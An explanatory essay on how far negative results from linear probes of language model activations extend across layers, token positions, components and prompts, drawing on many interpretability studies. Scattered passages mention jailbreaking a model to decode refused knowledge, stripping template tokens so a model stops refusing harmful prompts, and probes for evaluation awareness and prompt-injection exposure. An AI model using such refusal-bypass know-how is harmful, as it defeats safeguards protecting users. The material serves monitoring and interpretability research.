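# How far negative probing results extend: layers, token positions and inputs

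## What does a probe test, and what does a negative result say?

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a concept from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The concept can be anything that people can label, such as whether a statement is true, whether a prompt comes from a safety test, or whether the model is about to refuse. Probes are most useful where a model's own answers are a poor guide to what it represents internally. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, separates two reasons for a wrong answer. The concept may be absent from the model's internal representation, or it may be present while the model fails to express it. Reading the activations directly is a way to tell these cases apart.

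A probing result is negative when the probe does no better than its baseline, the score that someone could reach without the model's processing. Such a result covers only the layers, tokens and prompts that the study tested, though people often take it to mean that the model lacks the concept altogether. How well it supports that broader conclusion depends on where in the model the concept could be represented and which prompts bring it out.

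### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Meta's open models Llama-2-7B and Llama 3.3 70B have 32 and 80 layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. What one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. In probing, an activation is the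 vector the model holds at one layer for one token.

Each layer has two parts. Attention lets one position read others: several attention heads work in parallel, and each gives every position it can see a weight, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the stream at its own position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the whole update as a sum:

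state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Since the MLP never looks sideways, attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another, as *Sightline* (2026) notes. (Hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with so-called state-space layers, have a second route.)

In models that generate text, the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt "The bank was muddy after the flood," nothing up to the token "bank" indicates whether it means a riverside or a business. A probe for that distinction must fail there, however capable the model, but it may succeed a few tokens later. Many studies probe the last token because it is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt, but it contains only the information that attention has moved there.

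### Training and scoring a probe

A site is a place where a probe can read, specified by layer, token position and, where it matters, component (residual stream, attention output or MLP output). For example, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave 100 prompts to Llama 3.3 70B that conflict mildly with common values, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 of them and gave a substantive answer on the other 58. The question is whether a probe could predict which it would do before it wrote anything.

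Jalal-Kamali ran each prompt through the model and stored the residual stream at the last prompt token, at every fourth layer, which gave one vector of 8,192 numbers per layer. A panel of language models labeled each prompt by judging the reply. Jalal-Kamali then fitted a separate linear probe for each of these layers. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products, so that score = w · a + b, where a is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, chooses weights that make the score high for one class and low for the other, with a penalty on large weights. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) instead subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and uses the difference as w. If the concept is a quantity, linear regression replaces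 the classifier.

With 8,192 weights and 100 prompts, a probe can fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is anything to find, so it has to be scored on prompts it never saw. Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into five parts, fitted the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this so that each part was tested once. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5 even with a 42 to 58 split. Many other studies report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, for which guessing also gives 0.5.

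The last step is to compare the probe with a baseline, and Jalal-Kamali used two. The first was the pipeline's score on meaningless labels, found by shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire procedure 200 times per layer. The second was a probe trained on the activations of a much smaller model that had not written any of the replies. It measured how much the prompts alone give away, since some are more ambiguous than others, and it scored 0.72. The 70B model's probes scored 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. So the later layers hold something beyond the ambiguity of the prompts, although part of the margin may come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail. Someone who had probed only layer 20 might well have reported a negative result, because the score there was only 0.02 above the small model's.

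What a negative result means depends on the baseline. *FactoryBench* lists four safeguards: shuffled labels, a probe on simple statistics of the raw input, a probe on an untrained network of the same design, and test cases that share no episode with the training cases. A probe that does no better than one trained on shuffled labels has found no usable trace of the concept. Failing to beat a predictor that sees only the input words is a weaker finding. If the word "terrible" identifies most negative reviews, a word-counting baseline will score high, and a probe that only matches it may still be reading a good representation of sentiment.

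A study that fits one probe per layer must also decide which layer to report. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) chooses the layer on separate validation data. It treats the score of a layer chosen on the test set only as an upper bound, because choosing a layer by its test score inflates the reported result. This upper bound is useful for a negative result, because if the layer with the best test score doesn't beat the baseline, no other way of choosing among the probed layers would have done so on those prompts.

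### How little a study usually reads

A 32-layer model processing a 200-token prompt produces 32 × 200 = 6,400 residual-stream activations, one for each layer at each token. Probing every layer at the last token covers 32 of them, or half a percent. Including the attention and MLP outputs triples the total to 19,200. Some researchers train a probe on each attention head, which *Activations as Features* (2025) describes as common. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 head outputs at every token and more than 200,000 over the prompt.

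These counts somewhat exaggerate the gap. Neighbouring layers at the same token share most of their content, because the residual stream is a running sum, so probing every fourth layer covers depth better than the fraction suggests. Token positions overlap less, because two positions share only what their tokens have in common and what attention has copied between them. Reading the last token at all 32 layers leaves the other 199 positions unread. Pooling covers more positions with a single probe by combining the readings at many tokens into one score, such as their mean or maximum.

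Published studies differ in the layers and token positions they probe. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) probes every third layer from layer 6 upward, at the final prompt token. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probes every layer at each of the token positions that follow the user's instruction. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) probes only layer 15 of 30, at the token that names a box in sentences stating which object is in which box. It trains on 1,000 prompts and tests on another 1,000, which is a generous number, but all of them come from the same template.

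Inputs are harder to cover than layers or token positions, because nobody can list them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1,000 possible 200-token prompts, most of them gibberish, and a typical study uses a few hundred or a few thousand. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes to predict the numbers a model gives when a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its refusals) makes it answer questions such as the average IQ of a country. Their main experiment read the last token at every layer, and each input was the neutral phrase "This document describes" followed by a name. One set of names contained 222 countries, and the largest contained 2,282 political leaders.

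None of this is a fault in a study seeking a positive result. One site where the probe works on held-out prompts is enough to show that the information is there, and researchers sensibly look where they expect it. Whether the model uses the information is a separate question, which Jalal-Kamali tested by adding a vector for the clarifying-question behaviour to the activations. The behaviour became far more frequent. Showing that information is absent is harder. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that an instrument which lumps two internal states together cannot show that the model fails to distinguish them. A probe compresses thousands of numbers into one score, so it lumps together many states.

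### Four claims of absence

Someone who reports that a probe found nothing may have any of four things in mind, each stronger than the one before:

1. This kind of probe cannot read the concept at these sites on these inputs.
2. This kind of probe cannot read the concept at any site on these inputs.
3. The model forms the concept on no input.
4. The model cannot form the concept.

Even the modest claim about the probed sites and inputs requires sound labels and enough prompts as well as a low score. Shrivastava and Holtzman got weaker results for political leaders and invented names than for countries and occupations. They suggest that the jailbroken model's answers, which serve as labels, may vary too much for any linear representation to match them, or that the model may have no linear representation of these attributes. If the labels are the problem, we can learn little about the model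 from the failure. Too few prompts also make a negative result hard to interpret. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) recommend that auditors report a null result below the study's detection limit as "underpowered," not "unbiased." Even when a linear probe fails, the model may encode the concept nonlinearly. For example, in one test in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a small neural network reached an AUC of 0.76 on activations from which a linear probe got 0.64.

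To extend a negative result to every site, a researcher must either probe the remaining sites or give a reason why they cannot hold the concept. The transformer's structure supplies some of these reasons. If the concept depends on a word at position 150 of a 200-token prompt, no earlier position can contain it, and the search shrinks from 200 × 32 = 6,400 residual-stream sites to 51 × 32 = 1,632. Liang and colleagues add that in a standard transformer the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, so a search of the full stream misses no separate channel between layers. It can still miss a concept that is easy to detect in one head's output but hard to detect in the residual stream, because the stream sums the components' outputs without keeping them separate.

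Testing more sites also produces more false positives. If a researcher fits 6,400 probes and accepts any that passes a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 320 will pass by chance even if the model has no information about the concept. The researcher can reduce these false positives by setting a stricter threshold or by retesting the sites that pass on a second set of held-out prompts, but a stricter threshold makes weak, real signals easier to miss.

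No sample of inputs can prove that a model never forms a concept. Negative results can support that claim if they come from varied prompts, including some in which the model would have a use for the concept and some longer or stranger than the original sample, with a new probe trained on each kind. When Shrivastava and Holtzman took activations for the same questions from a jailbreak prompt containing five worked examples, instead of from the neutral sentence, the correlation between probe and answer rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. This shows that a weak score on one kind of prompt is a poor predictor of the score on another. It doesn't prove that the model failed to form the concept on the neutral sentence, because the new probes may be detecting an answer that the model makes up for the jailbreak prompt.

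The claim that a model "cannot" form a concept is the hardest on the list to support. Mahran points out that if the object of study is the bare model, a prompt or a tool result is one more input, while fine-tuning changes the weights and produces a different system. On that reading, "forms the concept on no input" already covers anything prompting could bring out, and "cannot form it" adds that the limit would survive further training. Evidence for that would be a serious but failed attempt to train the concept in, or an argument from the model's design, like the one that rules out knowledge of later tokens at the word "bank." Probing a model with fixed weights provides neither kind of evidence.

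## Can a concept be readable at some layers and not at others?

Yes, and the differences can be large. For example, Jalal-Kamali's probes did far better from layer 36 onward than at layer 0, on the same prompts and at the same token. Layers build a concept out of simpler ones, attention moves it between tokens, and later layers may change its form or overwrite it. A negative result at one layer is therefore weak evidence about some other layers, and how weak depends on the concept.

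### What later layers can and cannot add

A transformer computes each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, so a layer's activations across all token positions hold no more information about the prompt than the previous layer's did. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves it for successive layers of a network. By this measure, the input itself would be the best place to look for any concept.

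A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer contains. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on probes, starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that a later layer can't contain more information about the input than an earlier one. It then reports that linear classifiers work better on the features of deeper layers. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point about BERT, an older language model. BERT's representation of a sentence provably contains the same information about any task as the sentence itself, but is far more useful in practice. When a probe fails at layer 5 and succeeds at layer 30, the layers in between have put the information into a form that the probe can read.

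A single token position can also gain information through attention. Before the first layer, the last token's vector encodes only that token and sometimes its position. By the last layer it encodes, in principle, the whole prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that for almost all settings of a standard transformer's weights, two different prompts never produce the same final vector at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read every concept there, because two vectors can differ in ways that a linear probe can't use.

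A calculation with known steps shows how the readable layer can shift. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a transformer that finds one digit of a number N written in base B. The formula for the digit at place D is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 1,234, B = 10 and D = 2, dividing N by B^D = 100 and rounding down gives 12, and the remainder modulo 10 gives the digit 2. Linear probes read B^D best at layer 0, the rounded quotient best at layer 2 and the final digit best at layer 9. The best token also changed, from the one holding the last digit of D to one in the output. R², the share of variation a probe explains, was at least 0.94 at each of these sites. The quotient was also highly readable at neighbouring layers, and some intermediate quantities were substantially readable before training, so the peaks don't mark the layers where the model computes each step.

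### Information that fades

Some information becomes harder to read in deeper layers. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token or one of its neighbours. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars," and of ordinary words split into several tokens, probe accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped within the early layers. It did not drop this way at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole name or word. They tested only Llama models and, among names, only those the models had learned.

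The pattern is less simple when averaged over all tokens. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that token identity was easy to read in the first layers, became hardest to read around the middle of the model, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. Scores on sentence classification and retrieval also dipped in the middle. So a concept tied to exact wording may look absent in the middle layers, where many studies probe.

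"Erased" here means hard for a linear probe to read, and models keep some information they don't need. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested a model on questions about pictures, and probes on the full residual stream could read details that the questions didn't ask about.

Fading also distorts comparisons between layers. If a probe for parts of speech scores 80 percent on both layer 20 and the word embeddings, which are the token vectors before any processing, the layer may still have added information. It may have lost some word identity, which helps with this task, and gained information from context that makes up for the loss. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes training one probe on the embeddings and another on the embeddings joined with the layer. If the joint probe scores 90 percent, the layer does add something. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that, with this method, deeper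 layers turned out to carry more information beyond the embeddings than separate comparisons had suggested. A negative result needs this check if it rests on a deep layer only matching an embedding baseline.

### Where accuracy peaks

The broadest comparison of layers is *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025), which covers 21 models. Six are transformers, nine are state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention, and six are hybrids of the two. Each model had to find a value in a list of 35 key-value pairs, or an answer in one of 13 documents. At every layer, a linear probe predicted the target's position from the last prompt token. Guessing would be right 9.1 percent of the time on the pairs and 14.3 percent on the documents.

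Accuracy peaked before the output layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, and in 35 of them it peaked between one third and two thirds of the way through the model. The seven exceptions ranged from layer 10 of 64 in Mamba2-2.7B to layer 55 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. The count of 42 is weak evidence of a real decline, because if accuracy were flat across layers, noise would usually put the highest score before the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell only from 100.0 to 99.8 percent on the pairs. Larger drops are better evidence, such as GPT-Neo-1.3B's fall on the documents from 65.0 percent at layer 9 to 29.3 percent at layer 24, its last. That is still twice the guessing rate, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated the signal but not missed it.

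For other concepts, probes work best at later layers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) probed seven sizes of Qwen2.5 for whether a statement is true, with 100,000 labels. Probes on the first layer were near chance at every size, with error rates of 0.40 to 0.48, and the best layer was 64 to 80 percent of the way through the model. Probing the last layer instead of the best one raised the error rate by 0.084 in the smallest model and by 0.018 in the largest.

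Probes for hallucination, meaning that a model's answer is false or unsupported, show how little one can carry over from one model to another. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026) the best layer was at 9 percent of depth in GPT-2 Small, 25 percent in Pythia-6.9B and 85 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that it also moved with the dataset. On financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no late drop at all. Averaged over the answer tokens, AUC rose from about 0.67–0.70 at the embeddings to 0.76–0.79 at two thirds of depth and stayed there to the final layer. (The profile depends partly on which tokens a probe pools.)

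The separation between two classes of text can also peak at more than one layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how far apart the activations for two classes lie at each layer, in 35 models and for seven concepts such as negation and certainty. He counted an average of 2.2 separate regions of layers per concept. That may be too high, because his detector counts very small rises in distance, but some cases are clear. In Pythia-1.4B, texts that differ in the order of events separated at layer 4 and again at layer 12 of 24.

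A concept usually becomes readable before the layer where probe accuracy peaks. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, probed seven 12-layer BERT models for grammatical properties. On average, accuracy peaked between layers 3.6 and 6.7, depending on the property. The largest gains over the previous layer came around layers 1 and 2, and for parts of speech the first three layers accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. When accuracy follows this pattern, a probe placed well away from the peak still finds the concept.

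### The chance of missing a short window

Suppose a concept is readable over 8 consecutive layers of an 80-layer model, and a study probes every 20th layer. Relative to the nearest probed layer, the window can start at any of 20 places, and only 8 of them make it include that layer. If all starting points are equally likely, the study finds the concept 40 percent of the time and misses it 60 percent of the time. In general, for a window of w layers and a probe at every k-th layer,

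chance of a miss = 1 − w/k when w is smaller than k, and 0 otherwise.

This ignores small corrections at the two ends of the model.

| Readable window | Every 4th layer | Every 10th layer | Every 20th layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 layers | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 layers | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 16 layers | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Published results give some idea of how many layers a concept is readable across. In a 42-layer model, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports about 80 percent accuracy at detecting whether an answer bypassed the model's written reasoning across 16 layers, from 10 to 25. Another signal, for errors that carry through the reasoning, peaked at layers 22 to 28. If these spans grow in proportion to depth, they would be about 30 and 13 layers wide in an 80-layer model. Probing every 20th layer would always land in the first span and would miss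 the second about a third of the time. Probes that missed the second span might still detect the signal, since accuracy outside the peak may be above the baseline.

At the edges of the range of layers where a concept is readable, a probe is only slightly better than its baseline. A study with few test prompts can't detect that difference, so it finds a narrower range than the true one.

The formula also assumes that the grid covers the whole model. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier hallucination study that probed layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last in a 32-layer model. Any window of four layers in the upper half would include a probed layer, but the study would miss anything readable only in layers 1 to 15, however wide the window.

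### Can one interpolate between probed layers?

There is a good case for extending a negative result from one layer to others, because the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers forward. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most features in the stream stayed relatively unchanged across layers. Hoang and colleagues measured how far each activation lies from the midpoint of the activations at the two neighbouring layers, relative to how much activations vary over the full depth. The ratio averaged 0.25 in transformers, so adjacent layers are fairly close. Probe scores can also be steady across layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), AUC varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three eighths of depth upward, for every model and concept tested, including sentiment and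 truthfulness.

But this evidence is weaker support for extending negative results to other layers than it appears. Hoang and colleagues' ratio covers a gap of one layer, so it is weak evidence about a gap of twenty. It also averages over thousands of numbers, while a concept may occupy a single direction that appears and disappears without changing the average much. The flat profiles come from concepts that probes had already found, which favours concepts that stay readable across many layers.

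Erased tokens show that a concept can be readable at some layers and not at others. A probe for the previous token, placed at the end of a multi-token name, must fail before the first layer because the vector there contains only the current token. Attention brings in the information in the first layers, and Feucht and colleagues saw it fade by about layer 9. Someone who probed only the embeddings and every tenth layer might therefore get low scores at the embeddings and at layer 10 and miss the signal between them.

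Which features persist across layers also depends on what they represent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, to compare features that stand for one fixed token with features that mix several context-dependent meanings. From layer 0 to layer 1, the similarity of single-token features was 10.7 standard deviations above chance, against 4.0 for the mixed ones. Most concepts that people probe for depend on context, so they are probably closer to the mixed features. The comparison covers only the first step of the model, where the representation changes a great deal.

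If a concept becomes readable and stays readable until near the end, one well-powered probe at around 70 percent of depth should find it, so a negative result there is strong evidence against such a concept. But probes at two layers would both miss a concept that is readable only between them. Ruling that out would take either a probe at every layer, with the stricter test that so many probes require, or an argument about how many layers such a concept must last.

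### Which component to read

Most studies probe the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes alternatives, including the outputs of attention, MLPs and single heads, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. When a faint signal from one component is hard to detect in the stream, a probe can be trained on only what a layer adds. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it and training the probe on the difference.

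Studies disagree on whether it matters much which component is probed. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to tell whether two words are synonyms, opposites, or a general and a specific term. They compared the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes on the residual stream did best overall. Probes on the attention output did best for one relation, but only in Pythia-70M and GPT-2.

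Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, got a clearer gain by separating the heads. Their probes had to recognise which of five relations, such as "child of," linked two people or things in a text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes reached 91.1 percent accuracy using the heads' separate contributions, against 86.8 percent using the combined state after attention. On Qwen3-4B the gap was much larger, 89.7 against 75.1 percent. Diera and Scherp's attention output had already mixed the heads together, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Popovič and Färber's probes also trained on only five examples per relation, and with more data a probe might learn to separate the signal from the sum. Neither study had a concept that probes could read clearly in a component but not at all in the stream. Their results suggest that probing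 only the stream lowers accuracy more often than it hides a concept, but a 15-point loss could hide a weak signal in a small study.

### Choosing the layer by rule

Several studies propose a fixed depth. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) ran more than 54,000 probing evaluations on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The best depth was around 70 percent for Qwen3 and near 50 percent for the other two families, so the paper recommends 60 percent. It also recommends reading the normalised vector that enters the MLP instead of the residual stream. In *Confidently Wrong*, fixing the layer at two thirds of depth matched the best layer in two models and gave an AUC 0.013 lower in the third.

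Wang and colleagues looked for a layer-selection rule that adapts to the model and dataset. Their rule uses intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent numbers are needed to describe a set of activations, calculated from each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours. This dimension tends to peak once in the middle layers and again near the output. They choose the layer at the first peak, skipping any peak that a steady climb soon overtakes, because they hypothesise that the first peak reflects meaning and the later one reflects surface wording. They then trained a small neural network on the chosen layer to detect hallucinations.

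On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper's rule for choosing a layer and the simpler rule of taking the layer with the lowest validation loss both gave an average AUC of 0.725. On summaries, the paper's rule reached 0.608, the validation-loss rule 0.591, and the worst of the seven rules compared 0.550. With a modest test set, a researcher using the worst rule could easily have concluded that the model contained no usable information about its own errors in summaries.

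For a negative result, though, there is little reason to choose a layer at all. Training a probe on each of the 32 layers and computing its validation loss took Wang and colleagues about 30 seconds per dataset. Choosing matters more for a detector that must run cheaply on live traffic. Even there "the best layer" can be an accident. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that ties decide the winner on a flat profile, and names the shallowest layer within 0.5 points of the maximum instead. (The layer that reads best may also differ from the one where deleting the concept does most damage.)

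### Reading several layers at once

A probe can also take the activations of many layers together. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), on models that control robots, proves that a group of layers holds no more information than the earliest of them. This applies to complete layers, which include the activations at every token. At a single token, a later layer may contain information that attention has just brought in from other tokens. In either case, a joint probe can combine clues that are readable at different layers, and it can subtract one layer's activations from another's to pick out what the layers between them added.

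Probing several layers together has had mixed results. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens remained in its answer. Single-layer probes levelled off at an average error of around 80 tokens in the upper third of the model, and a probe on all layers beat every one of them. On safety-monitoring data, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on all layers did about as well as one at 80 percent of depth, while a small neural network did worse on all layers than on one. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which detects whether an AI agent has read planted instructions, joining three adjacent layers lowered mean AUC from 0.964 to 0.956.

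A joint linear probe, which reads all layers at once, can match any single-layer probe by setting its other weights to zero, so with unlimited data it would never do worse. With limited data, it can do worse because it overfits. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads one token at all 80 layers has 655,360 weights and can easily fit noise in a few hundred prompts. A negative result from a joint probe alone is therefore weaker evidence than one from a layer-by-layer sweep.

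Other designs use fewer weights or use them differently. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) found no single layer best across its tasks and instead reads the path an activation takes through the layers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reads six layers spread from 30 to 90 percent of depth. Its simplest detector trains one probe per layer and averages the scores of those with a training loss below 0.6. Guessing on balanced classes gives a loss of about 0.69, so this threshold drops layers where the probe learned almost nothing. Its largest detector is a small transformer that attends across tokens and layers, trained on about 153,000 labeled transcripts, far more than most probing studies have.

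## Does it matter which tokens are read?

Reading the wrong token can weaken a signal as much as reading the wrong layer. Token positions are also harder to search because, unlike layers, they don't line up from one prompt to the next. The 57th token may be a verb in one prompt and a question mark in another. Most studies therefore either pick a token by its role, such as the last token of the prompt, or pool the readings from many tokens. Either method can miss a concept that a probe would find elsewhere in the same text.

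### Detecting wrong answers

The best-known comparison of token positions is *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave four models questions from ten datasets, let them answer at any length, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Most earlier studies had probed the last generated token or the last token of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens, the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city," the exact answer is "Hartford." A separate language model located these tokens in each answer, and the researchers used validation data to choose the best layer for each position.

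The table shows the probes' AUC for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions (the TriviaQA dataset) and maths problems.

| Token probed | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Next-to-last generated token | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
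| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

No position scored near 0.5, so nobody would have concluded from these numbers alone that the models hold no information about their own errors. But the choice of token matters more when the probe has to beat a strong baseline. One baseline uses no activations, only the lowest output score that the model gave to any of the exact answer tokens. It reached 0.75 for Mistral on trivia and 0.89 for Llama 3 on maths. Probes at the last generated token scored only 0.71 and 0.82, so a researcher who had read only that token could reasonably have reported that the activations add no information beyond the output. Probes at the exact answer beat the baseline in both cases.

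Orgad and colleagues also found that the signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, though less, toward the end. They saw this pattern in nearly all their datasets and models.

Later studies also found that the last generated token is a poor default. Wang and colleagues note that locating the exact answer takes either the correct answer, which a detector doesn't have, or a second language model. They read the last token of the first generated sentence instead. This consistently gave better detection than the last generated token, and cutting answers off at that point improved every other detection method they compared. They attribute the gain to noise late in long answers, where models repeat or contradict themselves or drift off the subject.

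Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied where the signal at the answer tokens comes from. In 12 models, they blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina," and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed. It flipped for some answers, while the probe's output barely changed for others. When they ran the answer through the model without the question, the probe's output again changed a lot for the first group and little for the second. The division between the groups is partly arbitrary, because a classification close to the probe's threshold flips easily, but the distribution of a separate measure of how much the question influences the probe also had two peaks.

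Well-known facts were more common in the first group and obscure ones in the second. So for obscure facts, much of the evidence of an error comes from the answer. A probe at the end of the question can't use that evidence, because the model hasn't written the answer yet.

Position also matters within a hallucinated passage. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured entropy on model responses in which annotators had marked the hallucinated tokens. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUC close to 0.8, but was only slightly better than guessing on the later tokens. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so averaging over it would mix one useful value with several nearly useless ones.

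Orgad and colleagues found the opposite for probes, which did better at the last token of the exact answer than at the first. The two results are compatible. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, and once the model has written the first part of a wrong name, the rest is easy to predict. A probe reads what the model has computed so far, and only the computation at the last token of the name can use the whole name.

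In some tasks, the signal is less concentrated. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on multi-step reasoning questions and their complete answers, then tested it on answers cut short. AUC rose steadily as the detector was given more of the answer, but was only 0.049 higher with the whole answer than with the first 5 percent. The later tokens may add even less than that, because the detector had trained only on complete answers.

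Probes for the truth of a given statement, rather than of a model's own answer, also require a choice of token. Most read the full stop at the end of a sentence such as "Boston is in the US.", assuming that the model carries information about the statement's truth forward to that point. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reading the point where the claim becomes complete, and concludes that the relevant token isn't known in advance, so a probe needs a flexible way of finding it.

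### Harmfulness and refusal at nearby tokens

In a chat model, the prompt template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction, including a marker that ends the user's turn. The last token of the instruction and the last token of the prompt are therefore only a few positions apart, and the activations at both can depend on the full instruction. Studies of refusal usually read the last token of the prompt.

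Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two positions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that removing the template tokens after the instruction can make a model stop refusing a harmful prompt. This suggested that refusal is determined while the model processes those tokens.

Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so a probe trained on ordinary examples could be detecting either harmfulness or the coming refusal. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues also collected harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They clustered the activations of refused harmful instructions and those of accepted harmless ones separately, then checked which cluster each exception was closer to.

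At the last instruction token, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the other harmful ones. At the last token of the prompt, the exceptions grouped by the model's behaviour, and the same instructions were closer to the accepted harmless ones. Someone who read only the end of the prompt might have concluded that the model had failed to recognise these requests as harmful. The end of the instruction alone would have given little sign that the model was about to refuse some harmless requests.

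Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the activations, because the clusters alone don't show that the model treats harmfulness and refusal as separate. They took the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token as a "harmfulness direction." In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish the two directions.

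After each request, Zhao and colleagues added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No." Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction left it at "No." For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly," and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction could change this to "No." If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have kept the answer at "Certainly." Instead, it pushes the model toward words of refusal regardless of the question.

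This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that harmfulness is missing at the end of the prompt. The two clusters differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so comparing distances to them shows which difference is larger at a token. Harmfulness could still be present at the last token as the smaller difference. Training a probe there to predict harmfulness on all four groups of instructions would test this directly.

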